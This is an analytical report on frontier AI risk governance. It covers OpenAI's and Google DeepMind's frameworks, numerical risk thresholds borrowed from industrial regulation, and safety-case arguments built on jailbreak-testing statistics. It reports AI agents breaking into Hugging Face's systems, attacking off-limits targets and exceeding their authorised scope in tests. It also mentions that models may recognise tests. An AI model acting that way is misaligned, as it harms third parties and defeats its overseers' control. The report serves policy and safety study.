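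The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research together with misalignment. A model that reaches none of them counts as acceptable without further argument.

For a model that could help attackers, Google DeepMind may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what rival models offer. It treats a release as adding less risk if another company's model is equally capable and worse protected. OpenAI must announce when it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor and must still keep them stronger than the competitor's, while Google DeepMind's framework sets neither condition.

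The reviewers decide whether the *increase* in the likelihood of harm has fallen to an acceptable level, and the framework gives no figure for that either. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", so a model's benefits can affect how much risk is acceptable.

The framework doesn't make clear who the reviewers are. Its governance section is three sentences long and names no committee or executive, so readers can't check whether the people who approve a safety case are independent of the people who want to launch the model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that otherwise considers the new version an improvement, calls the section thin and criticizes the reliance on internal judgement.

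The public may never see the safety case. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities. This commitment applies only when a safety case fails, because the company would see no such risk in a model whose safety case succeeded. The summary that Google must publish under California's law doesn't have to explain why the company found the remaining risk acceptable.

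### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical and released

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first at that level. When experts tested the model against a well-protected browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

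In the same post, OpenAI justified the release by stating that it believed "Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its framework. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to that statement.

OpenAI's evidence addressed both people misusing Astra and the model acting without permission. In tests that used tricks to get past the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. With safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack off-limits targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

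The post gave no estimate of how likely severe harm still was, and it didn't state what refusal rate would have been too low. Suppose an attacker could try ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals. The chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The attacker would still face filters and monitoring, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the real chance of success is lower. Readers of the post can't work out how much lower, but OpenAI promised more details in the system card.

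OpenAI also relied on limiting access to Astra's most advanced cyber features. It planned to open them only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Under the framework, limiting access to trusted users is one way to make a dangerous ability safe enough. If vetting kept out 99% of would-be attackers, the invented model's risk would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million a year with no change to the model. OpenAI's finding therefore covered Astra with these limits, and wider access to the full features would need a new judgement.

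Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Agence France-Presse's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the release began on September 3.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule on developing Critical models. The framework describes security controls and safeguards for High models in detail but has no equivalent for Critical ones. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified these, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large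 training run for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt didn't apply while the rating was uncertain. Anthropic's old policy treated a model as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, but OpenAI's framework has no such presumption. OpenAI could also reply that the September post supplied the missing standard by describing what safeguards for a Critical model must cover. But the public first saw that standard on the day OpenAI announced that Astra had met it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company wrote it before or after it knew what the safeguards could achieve.

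### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its scope far better than Sol. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but did not name the standard.

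The most relevant rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk from a misaligned model with dangerous abilities. If OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards did not do this, the framework barred the model's release. But a poor result in a behavioural test doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards are insufficient, because the framework lets OpenAI rely on any of several claims, such as that the model follows instructions or that monitoring will catch it when it doesn't. OpenAI could in principle have released a less obedient model with tighter monitoring. It may have held the model back because the framework required it to, or it may have been more cautious than the framework required.

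No US law required OpenAI to hold the model back. In California, it could have published the bad result and released the model if its own framework allowed this. As a signatory of the EU's Code, it had promised to withhold any model with unacceptable risk, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. The decision is evidence that internal tests can stop a release at OpenAI even weeks before launch. Without a published pass mark, though, outsiders will not be able to tell whether a later version improved or OpenAI lowered the mark.

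### Incidents before any release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model that the company had trained for long tasks. A limited number of staff were already using it when it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity test. In another incident, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A risk report due at release would have come too late for all three incidents.

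OpenAI's framework required little at these earlier stages. The company had not rated any model Critical before September, so until then it did not have to find its safeguards sufficient during development. A High cyber model needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it isn't clear that a test in a research environment counts as internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The company extended its monitoring and promised to develop the framework to cover training and deployment together.

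Google DeepMind's policy has a similar gap. It requires a finding of acceptable risk before "high-risk internal deployments", but only for models that reach a threshold for automated research or misalignment. Continued development requires adequate security against theft but is exempt from the assessment of other safeguards. Google could therefore keep training and testing a model that reached the critical level for cyberattacks without finding that those other safeguards were sufficient.

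California receives quarterly summaries about internal use, but these don't have to include such a finding either. The EU's Code does cover this period, because signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

### What a company would have to claim before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring.

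A developer following them would have to argue that its training does not reward the model for cheating or exceeding its permissions. It would also have to argue that, if the model misbehaves anyway, the model can't reach systems outside the training environment, and monitoring will detect the misbehavior and pause the run before it causes harm. The developer would need records that the model can't alter, so that investigators could find out what happened.

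These claims are harder to support than those in a release report, because the model changes during the run. A company that tests a half-trained model and then trains it for another month has to argue that the safeguards will be sufficient for the model that results. It can reduce the amount of training between tests by stopping more often to repeat them, but this takes time and computing power. OpenAI had already estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered.

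The proposal's firm requirement is that companies have documents. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expected that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Documents that fell short of a safety case might describe the dangers and safeguards of a training run without concluding that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines also don't apply to internal use or release.

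The table shows when each text calls for a finding that safeguards are sufficient or that the risk is acceptable.

| Text | Before training continues | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Critical models | Critical models; High cyber models in large-scale use | High and Critical models |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | No, apart from security | High-risk use, for models at a research or misalignment threshold | Models at any threshold |
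| OpenAI's September 2026 proposal | Frontier reinforcement learning, ideally with a safety case | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By November 18, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the staff running the project could make the decision themselves at some stages.

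OpenAI's experience with the model for long tasks supports reviewing each increase in access separately. The company's tests had missed the model's failures, so a formal finding before internal use would have relied on the same incomplete evidence. The failures were discovered only through use, when few people had access. Approving only a small increase in access at each review limits the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

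According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards on December 1 that would require every developer to show it has adequate safeguards each time its models' abilities are about to pass a set limit. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Because the rule would apply before release and to all developers, it would answer the argument that a company that is careful on its own just falls behind its competitors.

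OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It suggested defining the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help develop a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

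## How a level of acceptable risk is set

The thresholds in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly describe what a model can do, and none of the policies gives a figure for acceptable risk. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear power stations have used numerical limits for decades, and researchers have proposed ways to do the same for AI.

### Why developers limit abilities instead of harm

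A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. For example, a risk threshold might require the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people to stay below 1 in 100,000.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a model's capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are and how well society has prepared. If the number of groups attempting a particular attack with a model rises from one a year to ten, the risk rises about tenfold. The model's test score stays the same, so a company that watches only the score would see no reason to act.

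Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test abilities directly. There are few past AI incidents to learn from, so risk estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

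A capability threshold still contains an implicit risk tolerance, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out. A company that requires a filter once a model scores 50%, rather than 30%, has accepted some extra risk, even if nobody there has calculated how much.

### Working back from harm to ability

Koessler and her co-authors, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first set a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which maps the steps between a model's abilities and the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it for day-to-day decisions.

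Say that the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and that ten groups a year would try to use the model for an attack. Without safeguards, the limit allows each group a chance of success of

1/100,000 ÷ 10 = 1 in a million

The company asks its experts what test score corresponds to that chance, and sets its capability threshold there. If a model scores above the threshold, the company must add a filter. If the filter stops nine groups in ten, the company doesn't need a stronger safeguard until the model gives each group that gets through more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, which is ten times the original limit. The threshold will be wrong if the estimates behind it are wrong. For example, if a hundred groups would try instead of ten, the threshold allows each group a chance of success that is ten times too high.

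Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit in deaths or dollars. Such a limit concerns what the public cares about, and a company can apply the same one to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that it doesn't guard heavily against one and lightly against the other. The company also commits to the limit before it sees the results, when it has less reason to argue that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. And because the limit doesn't require particular safeguards, it won't go out of date when better ones appear.

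Their main objection to their own proposal is that the risk estimates are too unreliable. A fixed limit also gives a company a motive to produce low estimates, so wishful thinking may affect the calculation instead of the limit. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can easily skew the total estimate.

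For these reasons they recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, rather than automatically block a release. This is weaker than a standard that defines acceptable risk by a number. They expected thresholds to carry more weight if risk estimates improved.

### The figures British regulators use

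Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, published the best-known set of limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The document divides risk into three regions. Regulators rule out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. They regard risks in the broadly acceptable region as insignificant. The tolerable region lies between these two, and covers risks that people put up with for the sake of benefits such as jobs, electricity or convenience, provided that the risks are properly assessed and kept as low as reasonably practicable.

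Each boundary is one person's yearly chance of death. The unacceptable region starts at about 1 in 1,000 for workers and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines and notes that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

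The duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, matters more in practice. Under this duty, which comes from a 1974 act, a company must keep adding precautions until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The invented model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a thousand deaths, or 0.1 deaths a year on average. A second filter that halved the risk would prevent 0.05 deaths a year. HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million in 2001, so the filter's benefit is £50,000 a year. Under the ordinary negligence test, a company could refuse a filter that cost more than that. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, ALARP would require the company to spend up to £500,000 a year. HSE also thinks higher values are appropriate for risks that people particularly dread, which would raise the spending limit further.

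Koessler and colleagues report that critics call ALARP vague and say it stifles innovation. However, it addresses a weakness of any fixed limit, which gives a company no reason to improve once it is under that limit.

### Rare events that kill many people

Individual limits work well for a factory, where the same few hundred people bear the risk every day. They work badly for an event that is unlikely to happen but could kill a thousand strangers. Suppose that the victims of the invented attack could be anyone in a country of 70 million people. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is

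1/10,000 × 1,000/70,000,000 = 1 in 700 million

This risk is 700 times lower than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, which is 1 in a million per person per year. The model could cause an attack that kills a thousand people every 14 years and only just reach that level. To reach the limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, it would have to cause seven such attacks a year. No government would tolerate that, so a limit for AI catastrophes has to account for how many people a single event could kill.

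Regulators do this with an FN-curve, a graph that shows, for each number of deaths N, how often an event kills N or more people. HSE's criterion gives one point on the limit: an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A common way to extend the limit to other numbers is to keep frequency times deaths constant:

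F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

The limit for a thousand deaths is then 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If the model could also enable a smaller attack, with ten deaths, at a frequency of 1 in 2,500 a year, events with ten or more deaths would happen at a rate of 1/2,500 + 1/10,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year. That is within the limit of 1 in 1,000 for that size. But the rate for a thousand deaths, 1 in 10,000, is ten times its limit, so the model exceeds the curve even though it meets the individual limits.

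The slope of the line is a moral choice. Keeping F × N constant treats a disaster with a thousand deaths as 20 times as bad as one with 50. Many people think the larger disaster is worse than that, for instance because it can overwhelm hospitals. If the limit instead falls with the square of the number of deaths, it becomes 1 in 2 million for a thousand deaths, and the model's risk is 200 times that limit.

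Regulators disagree by far more than that. The table gives their yearly limits. Koessler and colleagues take the two limits for events with a thousand deaths from a 2020 survey.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of one worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of one member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 deaths, transport of dangerous substances (UK) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
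| 1,000 deaths, fixed installations and tunnels (Switzerland) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The invented model's risk is exactly at the British limit for dangerous goods and 100,000 times the Swiss one. A company borrowing a limit from another industry could therefore find one to suit almost any model. HSE warns that its criterion for 50 deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry uses HSE's publication widely, but the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticises how such targets are used.

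Whoever sets a limit must also decide what it covers. US regulators allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but a company that applied the new limit to each danger separately could have imposed three times the permitted risk. For AI, a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to one model, to everything a company offers, or to the whole industry.

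Benefits are even harder to measure. Shipping regulators looked at aviation to estimate how much benefit justifies one expected death, and they measured that benefit by company revenue. An AI model's revenue would leave out much of its value to science, and Koessler and colleagues think AI may have no comparable industry to copy a level from. Regulators would then have to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves, which few have attempted.

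### What companies promised in Seoul

The companies made their most direct promise to set such limits in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate.

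This was a voluntary acceptability standard. But companies could define thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or the setting of use as well as by estimates of risk, and most chose capabilities. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons, as Anthropic did in 2026. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy.

Governments made a similar promise. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and intended to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Raman and colleagues record that in January 2025 a consultation led by the Future Society, a non-profit, was still calling for concrete thresholds.

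Raman and her co-authors, at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations that February. They argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They said a developer should act when a model adds substantially to a danger, before the increase becomes severe. For a model that anyone will be able to download, they suggested a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model later and users can remove its safeguards. They also said some thresholds should be applied without taking safeguards into account.

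They also explain how to treat uncertain test results. Suppose the threshold is a 20-point improvement in novices' scores, and a trial finds an improvement of 12 points with a confidence interval from 2 to 22. The average is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it. On their advice, the developer should test more people until the interval narrows rather than treat the 12 as a pass.

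They cover a much wider range of harms than most company policies do, including discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption, which build up over years and are hard to plot on a graph of deaths per event. For such harms they would rely more on qualitative judgement.

### How the industry describes its practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the developers' side in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). According to the forum, most frameworks use a capability threshold to trigger closer scrutiny and then a separate test of whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to deploy or train further. A risk threshold would belong in that separate test, but the forum's examples are mostly phrases as vague as OpenAI's, such as Amazon's "appropriately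 mitigate the risks".

The forum's members also disagreed on what to measure risk against. In mid-2025, Anthropic compared a model's dangers before safeguards with the world of 2023, while Meta asked whether a model made possible something that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not. A fixed baseline is consistent but may put a careful company at a disadvantage. A moving one allows what the forum calls "risk creep". If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the worst already available, then after 24 releases the permitted danger has grown by

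1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8 times

and no single release has broken the rule. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and object to it most strongly for downloadable models, since each one permanently raises the baseline for the next.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, checked how closely twelve company frameworks follow risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored them from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. One researcher scored each section, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

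The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, and 54% on the criteria for reducing risk.

Companies scored especially poorly on setting a level of acceptable risk. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for choosing one. xAI and OpenAI came closer than most. xAI named a harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm, but neither said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds.

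Copying competitors would do little to fix this, because nobody in the industry has yet produced a good example of a risk limit. A company that adopted the best existing practices would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes setting a tolerance.

The study measured what the documents promise, so a careful company with a short policy would score worse than a company that ignored a detailed one. The benchmark was also deliberately aspirational. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Some of the policies have since changed. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2, which it has replaced.

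### Who should set the level

Developers currently set the level of acceptable risk, and they continue to do so under the EU's Code of Practice. They know their models best and can revise a threshold within days when a new ability appears. They can also start before any government has agreed on a threshold. But they gain from a release while other people bear most of the risk, which is the usual reason for not letting a factory choose how much danger its neighbours should accept. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says that the final decision on risks and benefits requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures".

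A regulator can apply one limit to every company, so no company can use less careful competitors as an excuse. It may also have access to intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds, but they warn that checking compliance takes much expertise, and a regulator may have to produce its own risk estimates. An agency without enough staff would end up accepting the companies' figures, so its limit would not be strict in practice.

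Legislators have a better claim to decide how many lives a benefit is worth, because voters can remove them. They seldom write numbers into law, and the release tests that California and New York considered used the phrase "unreasonable risk" instead. Elected politicians can still judge whether a risk that engineers have estimated is acceptable. HSE based its limit for 50 deaths on the risk from oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Engineers produced the number, Parliament discussed reports on the plants, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

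The public can also object to a risk that is statistically low enough to accept. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the British authorities consulted on licensing adventure activities. The historical death rate was low, and regulators normally required licences only for far more dangerous work, such as making explosives. People wanted licensing anyway, and the rules took effect in 1996. The public can take part in such decisions only if it knows the risks. HSE published its first account of tolerable nuclear risk in 1988 for that reason, despite the view that public discussion would merely provoke objections.

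These roles can be combined. A legislature could require a limit and decide whether benefits count, a regulator could consult the public and set the figure, and developers could translate it into capability thresholds for their own models. Companies would then do the part they do best without making the decision in which they have the greatest conflict of interest. This arrangement works less well across borders. The people near Canvey Island could at least vote for the Parliament that debated their risk, but an attack using an American model could kill people in any country, and the Seoul commitments mention only the developer's home government.

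## Safety cases: what it takes to show that the level is met

Once a risk limit exists, a developer still has to show that its model stays below it. Safety engineers would expect a safety case, in which the developer breaks a broad safety claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Developers can already write such a case for the risk of a biological attack, and parts of it would be convincing. But tests alone can't show that a risk is as low as regulators require for disasters that kill many people, and much of the rest of the case depends on expert judgement.

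### What the company has to claim

Suppose the attack that the invented model could enable is a biological one that kills a thousand people. Without safeguards, the model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 1,000. The company wants to argue that, with safeguards, the model doesn't raise that chance significantly.

"Significantly" is too vague to test. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a full example together with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Their top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a class of risks above a stated threshold. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the company's claim becomes:

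*For the next year, people who use the model through the company's own service will not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with a thousand deaths by more than 1 in 100,000.*

The safeguards therefore must remove 99% of the risk. The claim covers only the company's own service, not downloaded copies. It also has a time limit, because people find better ways to use a model after release. In their own sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, and require a new case once that allowance is used up.

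Some researchers would leave out the number. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, also written with the UK institute, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) claim only that a model poses no "unacceptable" risk. They thought nobody could yet reliably compare a model's risk with a numerical threshold, and that a number would make the evidence seem more rigorous than it is. But without one, a reader can't tell what result would prove the claim false.

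### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

The simplest argument is that the model couldn't help an attacker even with every safeguard removed. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compare the developer's task to explaining why a robber won't steal a diamond, which requires no discussion of locks if the robber is an infant.

Goemans and colleagues' template for this kind of argument concerns cyberattacks, but the company can adapt it. The company first describes who could carry out an attack and how, concentrating on the easiest methods. If the model can't help with those, it presumably can't help with harder ones. For a biological attack, the company could borrow the stages in xAI's threat model, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes as ideation, design, build and test. A novice who needs help at every stage will fail if the model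 can't help with one of them, so the company may only have to show that the model can't help with the hardest stage.

Testing the model on a real attack would be dangerous, so the company chooses harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills. It then measures how well novices do with the model's help, or how well the model does alone, and compares the scores with those of trained people. The most basic claim in the safety case might be that novices using the model scored lower than laboratory trainees, which is narrow enough for a test to support directly.

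Each step from the top claim down to the tests adds an assumption. The company has to assume that it listed every important way to carry out an attack, that the proxy tasks predict real ability, and that the testers saw the best the model can do. It can check the last of these by training the model on worked solutions to the tasks. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than failure with ordinary prompts, but it isn't proof, because the model might be able to succeed by a method the solutions didn't contain.

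The argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities is the first to stop working as models improve. In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues wrote that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe, but they expected that any model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of these abilities. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues report that a year later, OpenAI said its models were close to its High threshold, and Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards for its newest model. Their example therefore starts from a model that can help attackers.

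### Arguing that the safeguards hold

In the second argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. The company concedes that the model has the ability but argues that attackers can't access it. The table adapts the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues to the invented model. The top claim holds only if all seven of these claims do.

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could be false |
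|---|---|---|
| 1. The model adds serious risk only by helping novices | Ability tests, interpreted by experts | It also helps trained biologists |
| 2. The test requests cover what an attacker would ask | Expert review | An attacker takes a route nobody listed |
| 3. The testers are better than novices at getting past safeguards | Testers' skills, time and pay | An attacker buys a better method |
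| 4. The model and its safeguards work the same way in tests and in use | Tests use the same or weaker safeguards | The model recognises tests |
| 5. The company's calculation doesn't understate the risk | Expert estimates of attackers' numbers and patience | Attackers are more patient than expected |
| 6. The company fixes new weaknesses within a month | Constant testing and a written plan | The company is slow to restrict a profitable product |
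| 7. The safeguards stay switched on | Company policy and security | Staff switch them off by mistake |

In the example, a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company trains the model to refuse, filters questions and answers, checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report a jailbreak, a way to trick the model into giving forbidden help. It hires skilled testers and pays them large sums if they get past the safeguards. The testers own no shares in the company, so they don't profit if the safeguards appear to work.

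The example supports the last claim with little more than the company's policies and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. But an internal setting, not an outsider, caused the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters. A company writing this part of the case today should therefore test its filters on every route by which people reach the model.

The calculation also assumes that barriers outside the company keep working. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes safeguards on orders of synthetic DNA and other supplies. These safeguards matter even more for specialized biological models, which can't refuse a request because they have no representation of a user's intent. If the company's model can operate such tools for a customer, the safety case has to cover the model and the tools used together.

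### Arguing that the model can be trusted

The third argument is that the model could help with an attack but won't, like a robber who is free and able to steal but doesn't. The company would have to show that the model refuses to help whatever anyone types, even without filters. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give two reasons why good behaviour in tests might not last. Users may together put far more effort into tricking the model than the testers did, and a rare input no tester tried may set off dangerous behaviour. They thought ruling out these problems in advanced models would probably take fundamental research advances.

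They expected developers to argue first that an AI system is unable to cause harm, then that safeguards would prevent harm, then that the system can be trusted, and eventually that other AI systems advise that it is safe. The fourth argument depends on the third, because an AI adviser could only help if its developer had already shown that the adviser was trustworthy.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

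Much of the evidence for a safeguard comes from people trying to defeat it. Suppose the company's testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

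A safeguard that fails 1% of the time would pass this test about once in 20 tries. If people make 100,000 real attempts a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 successes. To bring the bound down to one success a year, the company would need about 300,000 test attempts without a failure.

Success here means getting a forbidden answer, and most forbidden answers won't lead to an attack. If each attacker tried only once, a 1% success rate would be just low enough for the company, since it would cut a risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. With ten tries per attacker, the risk would rise to roughly 1 in 10,000.

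Published results can be hard to interpret. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. At that rate, the model would answer six of 300 requests. A reader can't tell from the rate alone whether those six answers would be trivial or deal with the hardest part of an attack.

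The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 attempts consist of ten methods tried 30 times each, and a given method either always works or never does, the company has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

The greater problem is that attackers learn and share what they find. If one attempt in 10,000 turns up a trick that works every time, the 300 tests would have a 97% chance of missing it. With 100,000 real attempts a year, somebody would find it after about five weeks on average, and could post it online even without wanting to harm anyone. Anyone who read the post would then succeed at the first attempt, making the 1% bound useless.

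### Measuring the attacker's effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Testers work through a set of harmful requests, for months if necessary, and the company records how many each tester gets answered and in how many hours. This fits real attackers better than a success rate does, because the testers also learn as they go. The company then calculates the added risk. For an attack of a fixed size, the calculation simplifies to:

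added risk = attempts per year × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance without any model)

In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by using up the attacker's time until he gives up. Say that ten novices a year would each spend 20 weeks on an attack with an unrestricted model, and that the model would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is

10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000 per year

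Tests suggest that getting past the safeguards would take another 40 weeks. If only 1 in 100 of these novices would persist for the full 60 weeks, the added risk falls to 1 in 100,000 and the company meets its limit. If 1 in 10 would persist, the risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. Testing the model can't show how many would persist, so the result depends on the experts' guess. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

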